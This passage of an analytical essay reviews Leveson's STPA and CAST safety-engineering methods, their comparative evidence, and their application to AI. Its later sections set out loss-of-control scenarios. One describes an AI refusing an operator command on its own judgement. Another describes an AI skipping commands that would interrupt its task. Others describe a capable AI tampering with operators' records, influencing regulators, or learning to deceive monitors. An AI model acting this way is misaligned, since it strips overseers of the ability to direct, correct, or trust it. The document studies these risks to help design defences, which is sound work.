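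*STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) recommends also looking for scenarios in other parts of the loop. A faulty switch could report the wrong position, a stray signal could start the beam without a command, or the accelerator could respond to a correct command with the wrong current.

The scenario about the counter benefits from hindsight, but anyone who knew that the turntable had a field-light position could have written the table entry in 1983. AECL's analysts gave the comparable box in their fault tree a tiny probability, whereas STPA would have required them to ask how the error could happen and what would prevent it.

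### CAST and the Moerdijk explosion

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) applies the same model after an accident. Investigators draw the control structure and ask, level by level, why the controls did not work and why people's decisions made sense to them at the time. Leveson used it to analyze the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands.

Operators were warming a reactor with ethylbenzene to restart it after replacing its catalyst. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst, which produced gas and raised the pressure. An automatic system then closed the outlet to the flare, the stack that burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out of it. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded. The blast and burning catalyst pellets hit two people. Leveson points out that the protection devices had all worked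 as designed.

The operators had kept adding heat when the reactor was already too hot. They thought it was warming too slowly, because the display did not show how fast the temperature was rising and the reactor had too few sensors to detect hot spots. They had no training in starting up the plant, and they expected alarms and pressure swings during a start-up. The control system, which the designers had configured for normal running, gave them almost no help.

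Operators without the necessary experience had written the start-up instructions, and no safety expert had reviewed them. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests, even after similar incidents at other Shell plants. Dutch inspectors mainly checked that the company had documented procedures.

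These facts came from the Dutch Safety Board's investigation, which Leveson praises for going well beyond a list of failures. CAST organised the causes but did not uncover them by itself. It also exposed questions the investigation had left unanswered, such as why the designers had not given the control system an emergency stop.

Moerdijk also suggests a limit to STPA. The plant's hazard analysts shared the false belief about the catalyst, and a better diagram would not have corrected it. Leveson proposes recording such assumptions during the analysis and then monitoring them. A rule that any change in the catalyst required a new test might have prevented the explosion.

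### What the comparisons found

In the chemical industry, STPA's main rival is HAZOP, the hazard and operability study. A team of specialists works through a design and asks what would happen if conditions deviated from what the designers intended, for instance if there were no flow in a pipe. Leveson considers a 2022 study by Kamran Jamal and colleagues, including Thomas, to be the most scientific comparison of the two methods.

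The study concerned the carbon dioxide removal system of a fertiliser plant. Before the system went into service, an experienced HAZOP team produced 436 actions, and independent reviewers checked its work for omissions. The team still missed a requirement to shut off a seal-gas supply valve when a reactor called the methanator tripped. The omission contributed to a hydrogen fire.

An STPA team then analysed the same system without knowing about the fire, using only information from before startup. It had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team, took less than half the time and knew the plant less well. According to Leveson, it identified the causes of the fire and the corrective actions that the HAZOP had missed. It also paid more attention to unsafe logic in the automation, missing feedback, and conflicting commands from different controllers.

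This is a realistic test with experts on both sides, but it used an accident that HAZOP had already failed to prevent, so HAZOP could not have come out ahead. A fair comparison would also need accidents at plants that an STPA team had analyzed first.

Google's evidence has a similar strength and weakness. Klein (2025), an engineer at Google, says the company first used STPA in 2020. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) summarises a pilot that Falzone and Thomas published in 2021. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in a service. Correcting those defects early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. More recently, Thomas and colleagues reported that a team took 26 engineer-hours to find seven critical flaws in a design that Google had approved and was ready to ship.

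They also report several cases in which STPA identified flaws weeks before those flaws caused a major outage. That is better evidence than a retrospective judgement about what STPA would have prevented. But they do not say how many such cases there were, or how many outages STPA missed.

The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored a broader trial. In *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) report that about 20 experts from aviation regulators and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real aircraft systems. The experts found flaws that independent teams using standard methods had overlooked. Most also believed that STPA would have caught the Boeing 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice. But they already knew about the crashes, and much of the evaluation is based on surveys of their opinions. Thomas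 helped develop STPA, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors.

Researchers outside Leveson's group have produced more mixed results. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students in Stuttgart into three groups. Each group used STPA, fault trees and FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis), which works upwards from the ways each component could fail. The groups analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and each group paired the methods with the systems differently.

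On average, STPA produced 44% of all the software safety requirements that the three methods found, FMEA 33% and fault trees 23%. STPA took longer, at 116 minutes against 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees, but it found slightly more requirements per hour than FMEA. The experiment counted requirements but did not assess whether they included the most important ones. Each method's average comes from just three group reports, by people with little experience of safety analysis.

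Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found much less difference. One analyst applied STPA to a car's collision-avoidance system, and another applied FMEA to it without seeing the first analyst's results. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21, with 13 in common, so each method missed more than a quarter of the 30 hazards found in total. STPA gave more detailed causes, but FMEA found about as many software hazards, which counts against the view that older methods cannot deal with software. Because only one analyst used each method, it is impossible to separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst.

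In her slides for *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, Leveson claims that hundreds of evaluations all favour STPA, and that all those measuring effort found it took orders of magnitude less. The Stuttgart students' times contradict the claim about effort, and Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the two methods gave similar results. Leveson is more careful in her 2026 paper, where she writes that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist and that researchers still need to compare the costs.

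### Skill, effort and ranking

Leveson's main complaint about the published comparisons is that they often match HAZOP experts against STPA beginners, on systems too simple to reveal the difference. The criticism is reasonable, but it applies only in part to the Stuttgart experiment, where the students were beginners at all three methods. It also implies that the results depend heavily on the analyst. Thomas and Van Houdt say that a team typically needs an expert facilitator, a role that usually takes years of experience on large projects. Comparisons will settle little if critics and supporters can both explain away unwelcome results by whether the team had such a facilitator. Several trained teams would have to analyse the same system independently to show how much their results vary.

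The effort STPA requires depends on how far a team takes the analysis. *STPA for Program Management* (2025), a presentation about a training programme at Google, describes an analysis that took three people about 50 hours in total. The presenters called the result accurate but "not exhaustive". STPA can prompt a team to consider every command in its diagram, but it cannot reveal a controller the team forgot to draw. Leveson says experience in other industries has shown STPA to be cheaper than standard methods, particularly once people have learned it.

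Another objection is that STPA provides no way to decide which problems to fix first. In FMEA, analysts score each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to get a priority number of up to 125. Sulaman and colleagues note that STPA has no equivalent step. STAMP defines risk by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, but provides no scale for measuring this.

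Leveson replies that the numbers are not worth having. She cites two evaluations of probabilistic risk assessment, from the 1980s and 2002, in which the results varied by three to four orders of magnitude. Variation that large could make both rankings and absolute estimates unreliable. STPA teams can still set priorities by severity, starting with the worst losses. This helps less when dozens of scenarios all end in a death. The team then has to decide which are more likely, and if it has no explicit estimates, it will rely on unstated ones.

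## How have Leveson's methods been applied to AI?

In her 2026 paper on loss prevention, Leveson writes that plant operators now mostly supervise automation, which demands more knowledge and judgement than following a fixed procedure. She warns that introducing AI into process control "will exacerbate all of these problems" for these operators. Researchers who have taken up her work make the broader claims that her methods can explain harm from government algorithms or help people keep control of advanced AI.

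### Dobbe's seven lessons

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology studies how public bodies use algorithms. His *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) takes seven lessons from *Engineering a Safer World* and illustrates most of them with a case. Dobbe mainly argues that adjusting the model alone cannot make an AI system safe, and that analysts also have to consider the people who use the system, the people it affects, and the institutions and rules around it.

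| Lesson | Dobbe's illustration |
|---|---|
| High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Engineers can correct bias in a crime-prediction model, but biased policing still produces more arrests in over-policed districts, and those arrests become new training data |
| Accidents involve the whole social and technical system | A Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida in 2016. Both drivers made errors, but the car's design also let its driver stop paying attention for long periods |
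| Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk | The Dutch authorities used a risk-classification system in a benefits scandal that saw more than 26,000 families wrongly accused of fraud |
| Operator error is a product of the operator's environment | An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its driver looked at a phone. Uber had poor oversight of its drivers and no adequate defence against complacency |
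| Reliable software is not necessarily safe | Language models are so flexible that developers struggle to write reasonable safety requirements for them |
| Systems drift towards higher risk | No single case; Dobbe recommends audits, accident investigations and incident reporting |
| Blame gets in the way of learning | Under competitive pressure, Boeing skipped checks on how new engines would affect the 737 MAX's automation |

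The two car crashes are the best evidence here because the findings come from official investigators. Tesla first said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white trailer against a bright sky. The investigators found that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path, so it had not malfunctioned, and a more reliable copy of the same system would also have hit the truck.

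The benefits case depends more on Dobbe's interpretation. He treats the Dutch system as a controller that acted on families without any model of what a false accusation would do to them. He argues that if its designers had included the families' finances and health in the analysis, they would have seen the hazard and required a proper way to contest a decision. That is plausible, but somebody would first have had to decide that harm to the families counted as a loss, and a hazard analysis does not make that decision. Dobbe also warns that these methods can entrench existing power relations, and he wants the people at risk to have a say in the design.

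He interpreted all these cases after the event, so they show that Leveson's lessons fit AI accidents, but not that her methods would have prevented them. He also accepts that AI's flexibility makes it hard to specify safety constraints, and suggests that trying to specify them may reveal when not to use AI at all.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, in which 96 experts reviewed the risks of general-purpose AI and the technical means of reducing them. Dobbe objects that much of this work mistakes a model's reliability for safety. He also borrows the term "curse of flexibility" from *Safeware*. Software has few physical limits, so designers keep adding functions until nobody can understand the result. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, because safety is a property of a whole system with a purpose, and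 a model on its own is not a whole system and has no purpose.

The conclusion is too strong if it means that nobody can analyse such a model. Analysts can study one chosen use of it, as Dobbe and two colleagues had already done with image generators.

### What STPA found outside the model

Shalaleh Rismani of McGill University led two studies that tried STPA on AI. For the earlier one, *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed eight people who built or evaluated image generators and held workshops with 15 artists. They applied STPA and FMEA to three stages: preparing the training data, combining the generator with other models, and using it to make art. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours. They found hazards at every stage without detailed information about the model, which is encouraging for companies that build products on models they cannot inspect.

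In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) used STPA to analyse three systems: a Dutch algorithm being developed to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian project in which a learning program sets insulin doses for an artificial pancreas, and the use of image generators to draw storyboards for videos.

In the sepsis case, the algorithm could be acceptably accurate when tested alone, and a baby could still die because a doctor trusted a wrong alert or misread a correct one. An alert that doctors may ignore is feedback to them, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the program in effect controls them, even though its designers call it decision support. Rismani and colleagues therefore advise analysts to draw the control structure according to how people actually use the AI.

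With the image generators, several causes lay inside the companies. Developers often train a model on data that another group collected, and have no way to tell that group about problems. An analyst responsible for safety requirements may not have time to review the data before launch, and the team may then set a content filter badly. The insulin program, by contrast, keeps learning while it treats the patient, so a hazard that was absent when the engineers did their analysis can appear later.

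Rismani and colleagues regard such changes in capability as a new kind of cause that traditional STPA does not usually consider. These changes are only partly new, since the catalyst at Moerdijk also changed after the safety tests. Leveson's remedy is to monitor whether the analysts' assumptions still hold. This would suit a model that its developers retrain every few months, but it is harder to apply to a program that changes its own behaviour between one dose and the next.

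The studies show that STPA can include a doctor, a deadline and a data set in one diagram, but not that it finds more hazards than other methods would. Rismani carried out the analyses herself and checked the hazards against published research and expert opinion. Some of the hazards were already well documented. None of the three systems was an AI agent, meaning one that plans and carries out tasks by itself. Rismani and colleagues also note that a diagram of commands and feedback represents collaboration and social influence poorly.

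Other researchers have extended STPA into the model itself. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) introduces a variant called DeepSTPA, which traces hazards back through each stage of the model's development and down to its individual layers. One of its case studies is an automatic emergency brake that relies on machine learning.

### Sorting the causes of lost control

AI researchers use "loss of control" for anything from a sudden escape by a hostile AI to a slow decline in human influence. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) try to organize these cases by asking which part of Leveson's control loop has broken down. They assume that people are the controllers and that the controlled process contains an AI. They produce a table of possible causes that analysts can use as prompts when writing loss scenarios.

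The *decision procedure* determines what the controllers do with their information, and it can fail even when the information is good. A company may recognise that it should take an AI system offline but leave it running because revenue or an essential service depends on the system. Barrett and colleagues also describe governments that relax safety rules after a period without accidents, even though the lack of accidents may have been luck.

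The *process model* is what the controllers believe about the AI. If pre-release tests miss some of its abilities, the operators will choose safeguards suited to a weaker system. Overrating an AI is also dangerous, because people may depend on it for something it cannot do.

In the *controlled process*, the cause is the AI's own behaviour. Its designers may have intended it to put safety ahead of finishing a task, but training gave it the opposite priority, so it fails to carry out commands that would interrupt the task.

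In an AI service, the sensor might be a monitoring program, and the actuator, which carries out commands, might be a software update or an emergency shutdown. The monitor records what the AI does but reveals little about why, so the operators may not get all the information they need.

*Delays* matter because an AI can process information and act much faster than a person. By the time an operator has read an alert, the AI may have taken many more steps. The operator then has to predict its behaviour instead of reacting to it, and may predict it poorly.

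In one of their scenarios, an AI understands a system's purpose better than its operator does and refuses a command that would create a hazard. Whether the system is still under control depends on what "control" means. Leveson means enforcing the safety constraints, which still hold here. Many AI researchers mean that people can direct the AI or shut it down, which they could not do here. Analysts who use the table need to decide which kind of control they are trying to protect, because a refusal that prevents one accident may also show that the operators could not stop the AI in the next.

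Barrett and colleagues set clear limits on their work, which does not address alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals that people intend. Their table lists misaligned goals as a cause but offers no way to correct them. They cover one simple type of control system, and only while it is in operation, which leaves out training, the managers and regulators above the operators, groups of AIs that interact, and AIs that help or replace the human controller. They also say that there can be no evidence yet that the approach works for AI at or beyond the human level. If people could not control such an AI at all, a diagram would not help, but Barrett and colleagues reply that discovering this would be a good reason not to build it.

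They tried the table on an imaginary case in which an intelligence agency uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They found it straightforward to apply, and many of its rows were relevant. Since they wrote both the table and the case, this is more a demonstration than a test. They did not compare the table with other methods and do not claim it is the best.

### When the AI can influence its controllers

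The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, started some of its risk modelling in 2024 from one of Leveson's generic control diagrams. In a simplified version for AI, society oversees an AI company's leaders, the leaders oversee research and deployment, and those teams oversee the AI. Analysts can ask whether each controller has the information, understanding and means it needs to act. For instance, a regulator may have the legal power to stop a dangerous product but too few experts to recognise one.

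Unlike a reactor, a capable AI could in principle affect every level of the diagram, including its regulator, either because its owners direct it to or because it is pursuing a goal that nobody intended. It might tamper with the records its operators rely on, or influence the public debate that shapes the law. It could also weaken oversight without any hostile purpose, because a company that automates most of its research employs fewer people who might notice and report a problem. Each loss of oversight can make the next one easier, so the analysis has to cover an adversary as well as accidents.

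Leveson claims that STPA already finds scenarios with intentional causes as well as unintentional ones, and does not need to distinguish between them because the aim is to eliminate any scenario that leads to a loss. She is right about part of the task. A false report to the operator that all is well is dangerous whether a sensor broke or someone falsified the report, and in both cases the designer needs an independent source of information.

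The difference between a faulty component and an adversary also matters when engineers choose a defence and judge whether it is good enough. An adversary may look for a way round a new interlock, and can exploit whatever the analysts left out of their diagram. Two monitors that rarely fail together by accident could both fail if an AI has learned to deceive them. So although STPA can show where an attack would do the most damage, engineers still need people to try to defeat the defences, and to try again as the AI improves. Barrett and colleagues leave much of this problem for later, because their study excludes malicious people and collusion between AIs in different systems.

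### What AI developers do

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which state which model abilities would worry them and what precautions they would then take. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius examines how these documents described the search for hazards as of September 2025. The frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI mentioned workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasts, but no systematic method. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured search may miss, and recommends it as a supplement to existing tests and precautions.

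A company may do more than its framework describes, and Google has already used STPA on its own services. But outsiders cannot judge an analysis that a company doesn't publish.

Developers have shown more interest in another tool from safety engineering, the *safety case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the idea in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their frameworks, and that the UK institute made them a research priority in 2024.

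Leveson's criticism of late assurance is about engineering in general, but it applies directly to this practice. She argues that once a design is complete, correcting its requirements is so expensive that everyone is under pressure not to find a serious problem, and the assessment becomes a formality. Her example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that crashed near Kandahar in 2006. The inquiry found that assurance had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe, when it should have looked for features that might make it unsafe.

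Feakins and colleagues see the same weakness in safety cases for AI. They argue that most of the published work starts from a finished model and reasons that it is safe to release because tests have found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and the tests before release are only one part of the argument for its safety. A proper safety case would begin before training. It might record why a company removed certain material from the training data, or why its managers rejected a more capable design whose reasoning would be harder to follow.

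This criticism is sound, but AI developers cannot fully follow the aircraft industry's example. They choose the data and the training method, but they don't specify what the model learns, and some of its abilities show up only in testing. They will therefore always have to rely on late testing more than Leveson would like. That makes the pressure she describes more worrying, because the tests come just after the company has paid for the training.

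### Language models as analysts

STPA is laborious, and several groups have tried using language models for the work. Mylius sees this as a way to reduce the burden on human experts. The risk is that a model will invent a safety standard, skip a difficult case or express unjustified confidence. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues built a tool with several checks against such errors, described in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026).

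The language model proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. An ordinary program then creates an empty entry for each of the four ways each control action could be unsafe. The model must fill in every entry or explain why it does not apply. Eight automatic checks then search the result for faults such as vague requirements, claims of completeness and standards missing from a reference list. If errors remain, the tool will not produce a report for distribution unless an engineer overrides it and records the reason. The tool also logs every request to the model.

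Tetteh and colleagues tested the tool with five models on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, but the fourfold difference shows how much the result can depend on the choice of model. In a separate test, the researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a citation. Giving the model 21 written rules raised its average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2.

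They also ran STPA on the tool itself, which produced eight more rules, such as requiring the tool to record which version of a model wrote each analysis. When they gave a description of the tool to two stronger models, the two together found all eight rules, while a weaker pair found three.

These checks are good at catching omissions and careless wording, but they are much less able to catch a false belief, and they cannot add a controller that the model left out of its diagram. An automatic check can reject the word "adequate", but it would have accepted a clear, confident statement that ethylbenzene cannot react with the catalyst. 183 entries are also not necessarily better than 45, since the count doesn't show how many are correct or important.

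The tool can also have several models analyse the same system and show the engineer where they disagree. Its first version compared labels instead of meanings, and reported total disagreement whenever two models used different names for the same controller. The corrected comparison is useful, but agreement does not guarantee that the models are right, because language models that have learned from much the same text may make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. Tetteh and colleagues leave the final judgement to the engineer, who has to examine the models' points of agreement as well as their differences.
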